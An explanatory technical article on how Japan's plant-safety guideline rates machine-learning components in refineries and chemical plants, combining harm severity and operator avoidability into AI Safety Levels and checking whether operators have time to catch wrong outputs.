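# Judging whether operators can catch and override machine-learning outputs in process plants

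## Safety layers in a process plant and where machine learning enters

Process plants, such as oil refineries and chemical works, store, heat and react large quantities of liquids and gases. Many of these substances burn, explode or poison people if they escape, so engineers add several safeguards, some automatic and others dependent on people. In recent years plant owners have also added machine-learning software, trained on plant records, that predicts how fast pipes corrode, warns of problems before they become visible, and recommends operating settings.

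Such software is sometimes wrong, so a safety assessor who has to approve it must judge its avoidability, meaning the degree to which a person can still prevent harm from a wrong output. If a person can reliably step in, the software can be allowed to be less dependable; if not, other safeguards have to work without it. In 2021, Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes published guidance for this judgement, *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (the "plant-safety guideline").

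KHK's *石油コンビナート等における事故対策の推進* (2026), an article by a national fire agency official for a hazardous-materials association, reports that Japan's petroleum complexes had 425 accidents in 2025, excluding those caused by earthquakes. That is the highest count so far. One person died and 48 were injured, fewer than in 2014. Most of the accidents were fires and leaks. Corrosion and fatigue were common physical causes, and poorly checked operations were a common human cause. The economy ministry (METI) expects too few safety staff for a growing number of facilities, as its paper on long-term industrial safety, *産業保安を巡る環境変化を見据えた中長期的な安全確保に向けて* (2026), explains. That shortage would include the people who are supposed to catch the machine-learning software's mistakes.

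### One vessel and its layers

Suppose a refinery uses a steel drum to separate gas from liquid. The drum normally runs at a pressure of 10 bar, and its maker designed it for 15. Gas leaves through a valve at the top. If that valve sticks almost shut while feed keeps arriving, the pressure climbs. If nothing stops the rise, the drum or an attached pipe may eventually tear open.

Basic control is the first layer. A sensor measures the pressure, and a controller compares it with a target and moves the gas valve to correct any difference. This handles ordinary disturbances without anyone noticing. It can't help here because the gas valve is stuck and the controller has nothing else to adjust.

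At 12 bar an alarm sounds in the control room. The alarm itself doesn't lower the pressure in the drum, so an operator has to notice it, work out what caused it, and then lower the pressure, for example by cutting the feed by hand. Engineers count the alarm and the operator's response as a single layer because neither protects anyone without the other.

If the pressure reaches 13 bar, an automatic interlock closes a shut-off valve on the feed line without operator action. The interlock has its own pressure sensor, logic and valve, and engineers keep it separate from the basic control system so that one fault cannot disable both.

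The relief valve opens at 15 bar. A spring holds a disc against its seat until the gas pushes the disc off and flows to a flare, a tall stack where the gas burns. The valve needs no electricity or software, but it can still fail, for instance because deposits glue the disc in place or because the designer sized the valve for a smaller flow.

If the gas gets out anyway, the last layer is emergency response, which uses gas detectors, remote isolation valves, fire water and evacuation to limit how many people the release hurts.

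Among the layers that act before a release, only the alarm relies entirely on a person's response. Its performance is also the hardest to predict, because nobody can bench-test an operator the way a workshop tests a relief valve.

### Putting numbers on the layers

How does a plant owner decide whether these layers are enough? Usually in two steps.

The first is a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team of engineers and operators divides the plant into sections and combines each process quantity with guide words to get deviations such as no flow, more flow, reverse flow, more pressure and less temperature. For every combination that makes sense, they write down what could cause it, what would follow, and which safeguards exist. For "more pressure" in the drum, they would list the stuck valve as a cause. If software chooses the operating pressure, they should also list a bad choice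 by the software.

The second is a layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, which takes one scenario from the HAZOP and estimates how often it would end in harm. For this it needs the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each safeguard, which is the chance that the safeguard fails at the moment the plant needs it. The calculation is a multiplication:

f(harm) = f(initiating event) × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

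Suppose the gas valve sticks once in ten years, the operator fails to deal with one alarm in ten, and the relief valve fails one time in a hundred. Without an interlock, the drum would rupture 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times per year, or once in 10,000 years. If the company tolerates no more than one rupture in 200,000 years, the interlock has to reduce the frequency by a factor of 20, so its PFD may be at most 0.05.

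Engineers express that demand as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, as defined in the international functional-safety standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511. The ranges below are for functions that the plant calls on rarely, which in these standards means no more than once a year.

| SIL | Average PFD | Fails when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | between 1 time in 100 and 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | between 1 time in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
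| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | between 1 time in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | between 1 time in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve. The interlock in the example needs SIL 1.

Suppose the analysis can't count on the operator, perhaps because the alarm comes too late or the screen does not show what is wrong. The frequency without the interlock then rises to 0.001 per year, and the interlock's PFD may be at most 0.005. The company therefore has to buy and maintain a SIL 2 function, one level higher than it would need if the operator were counted.

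The one-in-ten figure is a common value in LOPA practice for a trained operator who has a clear alarm and enough time. It is an assumption of the calculation, not evidence from it. The multiplication is also valid only if the layers fail independently. If one faulty sensor feeds both the alarm and the interlock, harm can be far more frequent than calculated.

### Where the learned part sits

A machine-learning (ML) component is the part of a system whose behaviour comes from data, while the conventional software and hardware around it follow rules that engineers wrote. In its plant-safety guideline, the council gives the examples of software that detects signs of abnormality in process data and software that grades corrosion in images of pipes. The council also acknowledges that no ML component can be perfectly accurate, even in principle, because training data are only samples of reality.

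The guideline covers five uses, two in operation and three in maintenance. They touch the drum at different points.

Optimisation of operation is closest to basic control. The ML component proposes operating parameters that should raise output, quality or energy efficiency. The council assumes the component uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring. For the drum, it might recommend running at 11 bar instead of 10. If a bad recommendation takes effect, it can start the accident. It then enters the LOPA as an initiating event, the first factor in the multiplication.

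Early warning of abnormality works alongside the ordinary alarm. The ML component analyses many sensor readings together for departures from normal running, aiming to catch trouble 20 to 30 minutes, or as much as a few days, before it would otherwise become apparent. An ordinary alarm on the drum sounds at 12 bar, while a good early warning might detect the gas valve responding sluggishly the day before. If the component gives no warning, the ordinary alarm is still there, unless someone has removed it or learned to ignore it.

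The maintenance uses are less obvious, because an error there may do nothing for months.

Wall-thickness prediction estimates how much of a pipe's wall remains after corrosion, using data such as the pipe's contents, flow rate, material and pressure. One such system, from the Japanese instrument maker Yokogawa Electric, was trained on process data and two years of periodic measurements at 20 places on the piping above a distillation column. It shows estimated thinning on the operator's screen in real time. Pipe-image diagnosis uses photographs, which may come from drones, to separate pipes that a maintenance engineer should inspect from those that can wait. Equipment-deterioration diagnosis tracks the wear of individual parts over months so that the owner can replace them at the right time.

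A wrong output from any of these three can leave a weak wall in service, though it does not raise the pressure in the drum. The interlock at 13 bar and the relief valve at 15 bar are set for a drum and pipes that can still hold 15 bar. If corrosion has thinned a connected pipe so much that it bursts at 11 bar, neither acts in time, and the LOPA calculation for high pressure no longer describes the plant. For wall-thickness prediction, the council assumes that no independent system would stop the contents from leaking. Safety can therefore depend more on seemingly harmless advice to a maintenance planner than on a control-room recommendation backed by an interlock.

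All five have industrial examples. *信頼性評価実用例概要（7例）* (2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, summarises seven assessments of systems from named companies. They include pipe-image diagnosis at Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC, and operational optimisation at the refiner ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks.

The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes sees a role for machine learning at every stage of an accident, including emergency decisions. It chose the five uses because most projects at the time aimed at maintenance and operation. Its slides on the guideline, *プラント保安分野ＡＩ信頼性評価ガイドライン及び活用事例集について*, describe a progression in which people first inspect and decide, then drones and sensors gather data for people to decide on, and finally AI judges and responds. In a note on the same slide, the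 council expects AI mainly to support human judgement for the time being.

An ML component can replace the interlock only within narrow limits. The council prohibits assigning SIL 2 or higher to an ML component, based on the international discussion as of March 2021. Even SIL 1 is hard to apply, because the functional-safety standards prescribe software development techniques for each level but set no failure probability, which would be hard to justify for software. The council does let developers use the SIL 1 range, one dangerous failure per 10 to 100 demands, as a reference when they set a target for dangerous misjudgements. They may have to adjust that target after trials.

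Conventional safeguards and people must then provide the rest of the protection. The council openly accepts a less accurate ML component if the early-warning system tells an operator to check the plant before anyone acts and does not shut the plant down by itself. This applies the operator's factor of ten from the LOPA again, here to lower the accuracy required of the software.

### The origin of the avoidability judgement

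The discount has a precedent outside the process industries. In June 2020, Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute, issued *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン*, a general quality guideline for machine learning that applies to anything from online shops to automated driving. For safety, it includes a table that bases the requirements for the ML component on how severe the possible harm is and how able people are to avoid it.

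The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, and the interior ministry's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA) adopted this scheme and rewrote both sides of the table for plants. The three have met regularly as a council since 2014, according to FDMA's *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドライン等* (2020), the announcement of the first edition. Their version has three classes of avoidability: the output takes effect directly, a person confirms it first, or it only informs a person who decides.

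The classes record only whether an operator stands between the output and the plant, while LOPA requires an estimate of how often the operator fails. An attentive engineer with an hour to spare and a tired one with two minutes fall into the same class. This makes the table quick to use, as the council wanted for a simple assessment, but the class alone cannot justify a PFD.

Both documents have been revised. The council published the first edition of the AI reliability assessment guidelines in November 2020 and the second in March 2021. According to FDMA's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, the second edition clarified how the assessment relates to HAZOP and similar methods, and added answers to common questions and the seven worked examples. The second edition still appears to be current, since the agenda for the council's meeting on 24 March 2026 has no item on a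 revision (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, *令和７年度 石油コンビナート等災害防止３省連絡会議 議事次第*, 2026).

The plant-safety guideline is based on the first edition of AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, which AIST has since replaced three times. AIST's edition list shows a fourth edition, in Japanese only, from 12 December 2023. The latest English edition is the third, from January 2023, and its headings no longer match the first edition's. It has separate headings for privacy and AI security, and it counts nine internal qualities where the first had eight. AIST has also added an annex on generative systems, *機械学習品質マネジメントにおける AI の新潮流への対応*. The annex deals with a problem that the five plant uses hardly raise, which is that a developer who builds on somebody else's large pre-trained model may not know what data went into it. The first edition's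 scheme, as the council adapted it, remains the one to apply to the drum and its pipes.

That scheme has three kinds of quality. Quality in use is what the whole system must achieve for the people who rely on it, for example that nobody overlooks a pipe that needs a visual inspection. External quality is what the ML component must deliver to make this possible. In this example, it should rarely label such a pipe "inspection not required". Internal quality covers the data, the model and its upkeep in operation, which a developer can work on directly. The assessor sets the levels for quality in use and external quality, and the external quality level determines how strict the internal quality requirements are.

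### What the guideline leaves out

The plant-safety guideline covers only the danger of misjudgements by an ML component. It excludes hardware faults in the computer that runs the component, errors in the conventional software around it, and cyber security. Following every step therefore does not assess the risk that an attacker alters the sensor data. Privacy, legal and ethical questions also need separate treatment. The owner must manage any changes the new system brings to equipment or procedures, but the guideline does not cover how to do this.

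Each assessment also applies to only one ML component in one plant. A company that installs the same wall-thickness model at a second refinery has to assess it again. Several models whose outputs are combined by voting count as a single component, because the council doubts that anyone can yet show that such redundancy improves reliability.

The council's guideline also excludes the operations of the personnel responsible for plant safety, including their procedures and manuals. Yet two of its three avoidability classes allow a lower demand on the ML component because such a person will check the output or make the decision. The guideline leaves it to someone else to show that the person can do this. The council warns that nobody can achieve the safety of a whole plant by consulting the guideline alone. An assessor who relies only on the table counts that person as a layer of protection without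 examining whether they can provide it, whereas a competent engineer would examine a relief valve before counting it.

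## Rating the harm and setting the level required of the model

The avoidability class is only one of the two judgements that decide how much the plant-safety guideline demands of an ML component. The assessor must also judge how much harm a wrong output could do. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes combines the two judgements into an AI Safety Level (AISL) of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1, which indicates how strictly the ML component must avoid dangerous misjudgements.

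The levels are unevenly spaced because they follow the SIL scale from functional safety. AISL 1 corresponds to SIL 1, and the three lower values all correspond to "no SIL", where the functional-safety standards set no special requirements and ordinary quality control is enough. Engineers have an established routine for ordinary quality control of conventional software but not of machine learning, so the scheme splits "no SIL" into three levels and uses decimals to keep them in order. Developers must apply ordinary quality control even at AISL 0.

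To serve as a SIL 1 safety function, an ML component that satisfies AISL 1 must also conform to IEC 61508.

### How severe the harm would be

The council uses five grades of severity. The assessor rates the possible injuries, the direct damage and, optionally, the wider losses, and takes the worst of these ratings.

| Severity | Injuries | Direct damage | Damage including indirect losses (optional) |
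|---|---|---|---|
| I | Death, disabling injury, many serious injuries, or an extremely large number of casualties | 100 million yen or more | Threat to the company's survival, or serious harm to its business |
| II | Serious or minor injuries, or a large number of casualties | 10 million yen or more | Specific losses too large to ignore |
| III | Very slight injury | Less than 10 million yen | Minor loss of profit |
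| III′ | As III, but the people at risk can easily avoid the harm | As III | As III |
| IV | None expected | Insignificant | Insignificant |

One hundred million yen was about 900,000 US dollars in March 2021. Direct damage covers repair, replacement, cleaning, disposal, environmental remediation and emergency response, but not lost production. A burst heat exchanger that costs 120 million yen to replace therefore reaches severity I even if nobody is near it, while a shutdown that loses far more in sales may not. Owners can account for lost sales in the last column. The council makes this column optional but expects owners to use it if they introduced the system partly to prevent such losses, for example by avoiding unplanned shutdowns.

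Severity II starts at injuries that need medical attention, even if the victim doesn't miss a day of work, so severity III covers little more than scratches. In a plant full of hot, flammable or toxic substances, few releases cause so little harm. Severity I is much broader and gives one death the same grade as thirty, although Japan's accident classes for high-pressure gas separate five or more deaths from one to four.

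The council requires the plant owner to take part in this rating, because a software vendor alone can hardly tell what a missed abnormality would do to a particular drum.

The assessor rates the harm with the independent safety-related systems in place. These are safeguards, such as interlocks, that work regardless of what the ML-based system does. If an interlock stops the feed before a wrong output can cause more than minor injury and minor repair costs, the severity is III. If such systems rule out injury and direct damage, the level for those harms is AISL 0, though the owner may set a higher one because of lost production. The assessor may count these systems only if the owner has confirmed their reliability by functional-safety methods.

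This rule fits badly with the LOPA arithmetic. An interlock with a PFD of 0.05 makes a drum rupture rarer but no less deadly, and it fails one time in 20 when it is needed. An assessor who lowers the severity from I to III because of that interlock treats it as if it always worked. I think the shortcut is tolerable when a LOPA has already shown that the remaining frequency of rupture is acceptable. Otherwise, it removes the fatal scenario from the assessment.

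### The table and its asterisks

The table combines severity with the three avoidability classes, numbered from the least human involvement to the most. In class 1 the output takes effect directly, in class 2 it takes effect only after a person has confirmed it, and in class 3 it only informs a person who makes the decision.

| Severity | Class 1, direct action | Class 2, human confirmation | Class 3, supplementary information |
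|---|---|---|---|
| I | * | * | * |
| II | * | * | 0.2 |
| III | * | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| III′ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| IV | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An asterisk means the simple method has reached its limit. The demand on the ML component may be more than current machine learning can meet, so the owner must either carry out a full SIL assessment or redesign the system. AISL 1 is not in the table because only a SIL assessment can lead to it.

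The table also doesn't account for how often a dangerous mistake occurs. The council assumes a uniformly high frequency, equal to the highest that engineers consider when they choose a SIL from a risk graph (a decision chart for that purpose). A model that makes a dangerous mistake once in ten years therefore gets the same level as one that makes it every week. This is cautious, and an owner who wants credit for rare mistakes has to do the detailed assessment. But the table also ignores whether one misjudgement could spread to several plants, because the council treats such spread as a more frequent event at a single plant.

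### The five steps

The table is the second of five steps. Before using it, the assessor asks whether the safety-related systems need a SIL assessment. If the equipment falls under the functional-safety standards, the answer is normally yes, and the assessor goes straight to step 4.

The council waives the SIL assessment in two cases. The first is when an established method such as HAZOP has already confirmed that the plant is safe, for instance because the ML-based system neither causes nor contributes to a dangerous scenario. The second is when independent systems of proven reliability keep the plant safe, so that a misjudgement cannot disturb the existing safety functions or controls. In both cases the assessor still has to check the result against the table, and if the table shows an asterisk, the SIL assessment is required after all.

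In step 2, the assessor looks up the entry in the table. A number leads to step 3, while an asterisk leads either to step 4 or to a redesign and a fresh start from step 1.

In step 3 the assessor looks for an external safety mechanism, which is conventional logic that monitors the ML component's output and limits or overwrites it. The mechanism lowers the AISL by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1, but only if the owner designed it on the basis of a SIL assessment and keeps it running at all times. The reduction applies only where the table gives a number. Where the table shows an asterisk, the mechanism can help only as part of the SIL assessment or the redesign.

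Step 4 is that SIL assessment. It divides the necessary risk reduction among the safeguards and shows how much, if any, the ML component must provide. The council allows only SIL 1 or no SIL for the ML component, so the owner has to change any design that would require SIL 2 or higher.

Suppose the owner of the drum wants an ML component to cut the feed by itself, in place of the conventional interlock. If the LOPA includes the operator's response to the alarm as a layer of protection, that function needs only SIL 1, which the council permits in principle. If nobody can count on the operator to respond, the function needs SIL 2, and the council forbids using the ML component for it.

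Step 5 converts the result to an AISL. SIL 1 becomes AISL 1. If there is no SIL, the assessor returns to the table and uses the number there. If the entry is an asterisk, the level is AISL 0.2, the strictest of the three levels that correspond to no SIL.

### How much the human role changes the level

In this table, a human check makes no difference at severity I, where the harm is worst and one might expect it to matter most. All three classes have an asterisk there, just as all three have a zero at severity IV.

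Human confirmation also helps surprisingly little at the intermediate severities. Compared with direct action, it improves the result only at severity III, where an asterisk becomes 0.2. At severity II, a component that shuts down a unit unaided gets the same asterisk as one whose every judgement an operator confirms. Most of the benefit comes from class 3, which takes the judgement away from the component altogether and has a lower requirement than class 2 at severities II, III and III′.

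There is good reason to give little credit for avoidability when the potential harm is most severe. The avoidability class includes no failure rate for the operator, whereas a SIL assessment that relies on the operator needs one, which other people can then challenge. For potentially fatal harm, the asterisk requires the owner to make the claim about the operator explicit.

It also limits what a redesign can achieve. The council suggests removing an asterisk by adding independent safety-related systems or by increasing human involvement. No amount of human involvement can remove it at severity I, and at severity II more involvement removes it only if the system moves all the way to class 3.

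That creates a temptation to classify a class 2 system as class 3. An early-warning screen that shows "abnormality likely" and prompts the operator to confirm is class 2, and at severity II it gets an asterisk. If the vendor replaces the words with an anomaly score from 0 to 100 and leaves the judgement to the operator, the system is nominally class 3 and the requirement falls to AISL 0.2, even though the model, the sensors and the operator are the same. But if the control room soon treats every score above 70 as an alarm and every lower score as normal, the operator is still following the component's judgement. Before accepting class 3, an assessor should ask what else the operator would base the decision on.

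### Working through an early warning

The drum's early-warning component can be dangerously wrong by missing an abnormality, by reporting the wrong location, severity or related variables, or by warning too late. The council has the assessor set an AISL for each of these errors, and the highest becomes the level for the whole component. False alarms are rated on a separate performance scale unless the owner sees a safety reason to treat them differently.

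If the missed abnormality led to a release that could injure several workers but would not kill or disable anyone, the severity would be II. The class is 2 because an operator confirms each warning before acting. The entry for severity II and class 2 is an asterisk.

The owner now adds an independent interlock that closes the feed early enough to limit the harm to a scratch and a few million yen in repairs. Since the design has changed, the assessor starts again from step 1. The severity is now III, and the entry for class 2 is 0.2.

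Next, the owner adds an external safety mechanism, such as a fixed rule that compares the gas valve's commanded position with its actual one and overwrites "normal" when the valve lags. If the mechanism meets the conditions, the level drops one step, to 0.1. The external mechanism alone would have left the entry as an asterisk, because the one-step reduction does not apply to asterisks.

The council skips part of this in its own early-warning example. Its executive summary tentatively sets the level at 0.1, but the detailed description of the same use assumes class 2 and no external safety mechanism, and the class 2 column does not include 0.1. An owner who copies the figure from the summary would claim a reduction for a mechanism that the plant may not have.

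The level required of a model that predicts wall thickness is harder to lower. No independent system stops a thinned pipe from leaking, so the assessor has no protection to credit in the severity rating. If a burst could kill someone, the entry is an asterisk in every class, even the one where a maintenance engineer makes the decision. The owner then needs a SIL assessment or a safeguard that doesn't depend on the prediction.

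### What each level demands of the developer

The council sets three levels of internal quality requirements, and the AISL determines which level the developer must meet. The requirements grow quickly from one level to the next. One example is stability, which means that the model should respond similarly to similar inputs.

| AISL | Internal quality level | Stability requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | Record the techniques used to make the model work on new data |
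| 0.2 | 2 | Test the model on data with small amounts of added noise and record the results |
| 1 | 3 | Formally guarantee a certain level of stability for inputs close to the known data |

At level 1, common techniques are enough. In cross-validation, for example, the developer trains the model on part of the data, tests it on the rest and repeats this with different splits. At level 2, the developer of the drum's early-warning model might shift each recorded pressure and flow by a fraction of a percent and check whether the warnings change.

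Level 3 is a different kind of demand. For a model f that sorts readings into "normal" and "abnormal", a formal guarantee around a known reading x would have this form:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

In words, no change in the readings smaller than ε can alter the answer. Exhaustive testing cannot establish this, because 50 sensors, each reading slightly low, correct or slightly high, already give 3⁵⁰ combinations, about 7 × 10²³. The developer needs a mathematical proof about the model. In 2021 the council described methods for such proofs as recent research that developers might use in future. The procedure therefore included AISL 1 before there was an established way to meet one of its requirements.

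A developer can address a requirement either by meeting it or by explaining why it does not apply. For a component that carries a SIL 1 function, an assessor should be very reluctant to accept that the stability requirement does not apply, because unexpected behaviour on slightly unfamiliar data is what makes ML components hard to trust.

Lowering the AISL does not always reduce the work, because the council also sets an AI Performance Level (AIPL) from 0 to 2 for productivity, and the stricter of the two scales determines the internal quality level required. AIPL 2 applies when a performance figure is mandatory or especially demanding, and it requires internal quality level 2. ENEOS and Preferred Networks set AIPL 2 for operating parameters that had to keep production and energy efficiency above a certain level. In a case like that, adding an external mechanism to lower the AISL from 0.2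 to 0.1 leaves nearly all the development requirements at level 2.

The exception is the balance of the training data, which has separate requirements for safety and performance. At AISL 0.1, the developer checks that each risky case has enough data. At AISL 0.2 and 1, the developer must also estimate how often each risky case occurs and plan the amount of data in advance.

### Other versions of the same scheme

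The plant version of the table is stricter than the version in the third edition of AIST's general guideline. The general guideline has separate tables for human and economic harm and a scale that runs up to AISL 4. Its three columns cover harm that people cannot avoid, harm they can avoid through oversight, and systems that always need a human check or manual operation.

A person who checks every output would therefore fall into AIST's most favourable column, where a possible serious injury gives AISL 0.2. In the plant table, the same person provides class 2 confirmation and serious injury is severity II, which together give an asterisk. AIST also gives some credit for an operator who only supervises. For serious injury, this oversight changes the result from an asterisk to AISL 1. The plant classes have no obvious place for someone who watches an automatic system and intervenes only when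 it goes wrong.

In the AIST table, human avoidability changes the result even for permanent disability, from an asterisk to AISL 2 with oversight and AISL 1 with a constant check. The plant version puts disabling injury in severity I, where the human role doesn't change the result. The plant version's caution seems justified, because both tables take little account of the person's time or information.

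Japan's nuclear sector has started from the plant version. In *Development of basic concept of quality management of the use of AI/ML*, Kawai, Onodera and colleagues (2024) propose changing the procedure for setting the AISL in nuclear plants, because the kinds and levels of risk there do not always match those in general industry. They keep a simple table with the same two axes, severity and human avoidability. In a companion talk of the same title, Kashimata, Kono and colleagues compare the quality requirements of petrochemical and nuclear plants to find what is specific to nuclear power.

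The nuclear scheme was still a draft, and Kawai and colleagues planned to try it on real ML systems to find its problems. Their choice of the two axes suggests that engineers elsewhere find them useful, but it is not evidence that a component developed to AISL 0.2 makes fewer dangerous mistakes than one developed to 0.1.

### Whether the SIL 2 prohibition still stands

When the council set the prohibition in March 2021, it said that future revisions would follow the international discussion. The second edition still appears to be current, so the prohibition applies to anyone who follows the guideline. The prohibition is not itself a law; FDMA sent the revised guideline to prefectures and fire departments as advice on 30 March 2021.

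AIST, also in Japan, sets a higher limit. The third edition of its guideline allows AISL 2 for an ML component and converts an assigned SIL 2 into that level. At AISL 3 and 4, AIST expects the designers to reconsider the whole system.

An owner who wants an ML component to perform a SIL 2 function would have to justify it under current functional-safety standards, and could not claim to have followed the plant-safety guideline. To follow the guideline for the drum with no dependable operator, the owner must use a conventional SIL 2 interlock or another redesign that reduces what the ML component has to do.

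## Checking that the operator has the time, information and means to act

An avoidability class describes how people and software are arranged, but it doesn't measure how well the arrangement works. Class 2 requires only that a person confirms the component's judgement before it takes effect. A system is still class 2 if confirming takes ten minutes and the drum can rupture in five.

The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes includes usability in its definition of quality in use, but its guideline develops only the parts of that quality that depend on the ML component. It leaves out staff procedures, manuals and ordinary software, including the screen that shows the warning. The assessor therefore has to check separately whether the operator can do what was assumed when the class was set.

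### Adding up the time

After a warning, the operator has to notice it, find the cause, choose a response and carry it out. The plant then needs time to react, because gas already in the feed line keeps arriving after the feed valve closes. All of this has to fit into the time left before harm, with some margin:

t(notice) + t(diagnose) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(process) + margin < t(left)

The time left depends on the process safety time, which runs from the start of a dangerous deviation to the harmful event if nobody and nothing intervenes:

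t(left) = process safety time − delay before the warning

An ordinary alarm always has a delay, because the pressure must first climb to 12 bar. An early warning may come before the deviation starts, in which case the delay is negative and the operator has more time to act than the process safety time.

The figures below are invented for illustration. One column is for the drum, where the warning comes 25 minutes before the pressure reaches the design limit of 15 bar. The other is for a reactor that has lost its cooling, so the heat from the reaction speeds it up and produces still more heat. Its alarm sounds three minutes before the reactor bursts.

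| Stage | Drum | Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 min | 20 s |
| Diagnose | 8 min | 60 s |
| Decide | 3 min | 20 s |
| Act | 4 min | 30 s |
| Process reacts | 3 min | 40 s |
| Margin | 5 min | 30 s |
| **Time needed** | **24 min** | **200 s** |
| **Time left** | **25 min** | **180 s** |

The drum passes with one minute to spare. The reactor fails, although without the margin it would seem to pass with ten seconds to spare. Even those ten seconds depend on the operator recognising a runaway reaction within about a minute of the alarm, which is optimistic during a night shift.

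The margin allows for variation in response times. Suppose the drum's five stages take 19 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. If the total follows a bell curve, it exceeds 25 minutes about 7% of the time, or about once in 15 attempts. The usual LOPA figure of one failure in ten is meant to cover every way the operator's response can fail, and lateness alone would account for two thirds of that figure. Real response times tend to have a longer tail than a bell curve, so the share of late responses may be higher.

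An assessor should measure response times in exercises with the smallest crew the plant runs at night. The assessor should also have someone time the walk to the feed valve, because estimates agreed in meetings usually leave it out.

If the total exceeds the time available, the sensible course is to rate the system as class 1, as though no person checked its output before it affected the plant. The council does not prescribe this, but crediting a check that cannot finish in time would defeat the purpose of the classes. At severity III, this changes AISL 0.2 to an asterisk, which means the owner needs a SIL assessment or a redesign.

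### When the component is wrong

The drum passed the test because the early warning was correct and on time. But avoidability concerns wrong outputs, and a wrong output can leave the operator without the minutes included in the calculation.

If the component misses the sticking valve, the operator's first cue is the ordinary alarm at 12 bar. If the pressure rises by 0.25 bar a minute, it reaches 15 bar 12 minutes after the alarm, but the operator needs 19 minutes even without a margin. The interlock at 13 bar, which acts four minutes after the alarm, therefore has to prevent the harm. An assessor who counts all 25 minutes has tested the operator only for the case in which the component detects the fault.

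A warning about the wrong equipment also wastes the operator's time. If they spend eight minutes on a healthy valve and another eight on the faulty one, the total rises from 24 minutes to 32.

The council asks that the early-warning component detect an abnormality "by a predetermined time", since nobody can do much with an alert that comes a few seconds ahead. The guideline doesn't specify that time, but the calculation for the drum puts it at least 24 minutes before the pressure reaches 15 bar.

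The assessor should also check which event a quoted lead time is measured to. The council's lead times of 20 to 30 minutes, or up to a few days, are measured to when the abnormality would become apparent, which may be well before any harm. If the component warned 25 minutes before the 12-bar alarm, the operator would have 37 minutes until 15 bar.

Minutes hardly matter at the long end of that range. The council describes a power-plant system that gives a warning three days ahead. Several shifts see such a warning, and each can leave it to the next, so the owner needs to make one person responsible for resolving it by a fixed date.

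Operators can take as long as they need to consider advice on operating settings. For example, the plant can stay at 10 bar while the operator considers a proposal to run at 11. Time becomes short only after the operator accepts a bad proposal, and the time available to respond is then counted from the ordinary alarm.

### When other standards give credit for avoidance

Functional-safety engineers have long had to decide when they may count on people to avoid harm. The British Standards Institution's *BS IEC 61511-3* (2003), the British edition of an international standard for the process industries, includes among its methods a risk graph with four parameters: the consequence, how often people are in the area, the probability that they avoid the hazard, and how often the hazard would arise without the safety function.

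The avoidance parameter, P, is the probability that people in the area can avoid the hazard after the safety function has failed. It depends on whether they can be independently warned beforehand and have a way to escape. The risk graph remains in Annex D of the second edition of the IEC standard.

Engineers usually choose the favourable value of P only if three conditions all hold:

- Something alerts the operator that the safety function has failed.
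- Independent equipment can shut the process down, or everyone can reach a safe place.
- More than an hour passes between the alert and the event, or the time is definitely enough for the necessary actions.

The favourable value typically lowers the required SIL by one level, much as counting the operator's response did for the drum's interlock.

The drum's 25 minutes are well under an hour, so its owner would have to show that this is definitely enough time. The case for that is weak because there is only one minute to spare.

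The alert condition is even harder to meet with an ML component. Engineers can often build an interlock that reports its own broken sensor, but a model that labels a dangerous state "normal" gives no sign of its mistake, so the alert has to come from a source other than the model.

P also describes a different human action from avoidability in the plant-safety guideline. People may escape a release that nobody could have stopped. Good evacuation routes may reduce injuries, but they don't protect the plant or show that an operator can catch a wrong output.

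*An Improved Risk Graph Approach for Determination of Safety Integrity Levels (SILs)*, from the consultancy Primatech, lists five factors that determine P in the standard method, including skilled supervision, the speed at which the event develops, how easily people recognise the danger, and escape routes. The paper objects that users tend to read definitions of this kind as extremes, with no value for the cases in between. The drum is one of those cases, so a small change in the estimated diagnosis time could move it from one value of P to the other and change the SIL of the interlock.

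ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related controls on machinery, also rates avoidance as either possible under specific conditions or scarcely possible. A worker may be able to pull a hand away from a slow press but not from a fast one. The choice of rating usually changes the required performance level, the machinery counterpart of a SIL, by one step.

ISO 26262, for road vehicles, goes further and attaches percentages to what it calls controllability. Its classes distinguish situations in which at least 99% of drivers can avoid harm, at least 90% can, or fewer than 90% can. Developers can test such a claim with drivers. If 20 drivers face a fault and all 20 cope, the result supports a success rate of about 85% with 95% confidence, because a true rate of 85% would produce such a run only about 4% of the time:

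0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04

The plant classes are not based on a percentage, but an owner could still use the method. To support a 90% success rate with the same confidence, operators would have to succeed in 29 exercises in a row, or about six for each of five shift teams. The result would apply only to the scenarios practised, and people who know they are in an exercise are usually more alert than on an ordinary shift.

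### A measurement that the model does not use

The council explains how early warning changes the operator's task. Previously, operators read several sensors a few times a day and judged from experience whether trouble was coming. With early warning, the component monitors the process in real time, and operators check each alert against process data, including the readings they monitored before.

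The readings an operator uses to check the component may also be its inputs. If the drum's pressure sensor reads 2 bar too low, the component may calculate "normal" from the false value. The operator who checks the screen sees the same value, so its agreement with the output adds no evidence that the output is correct.

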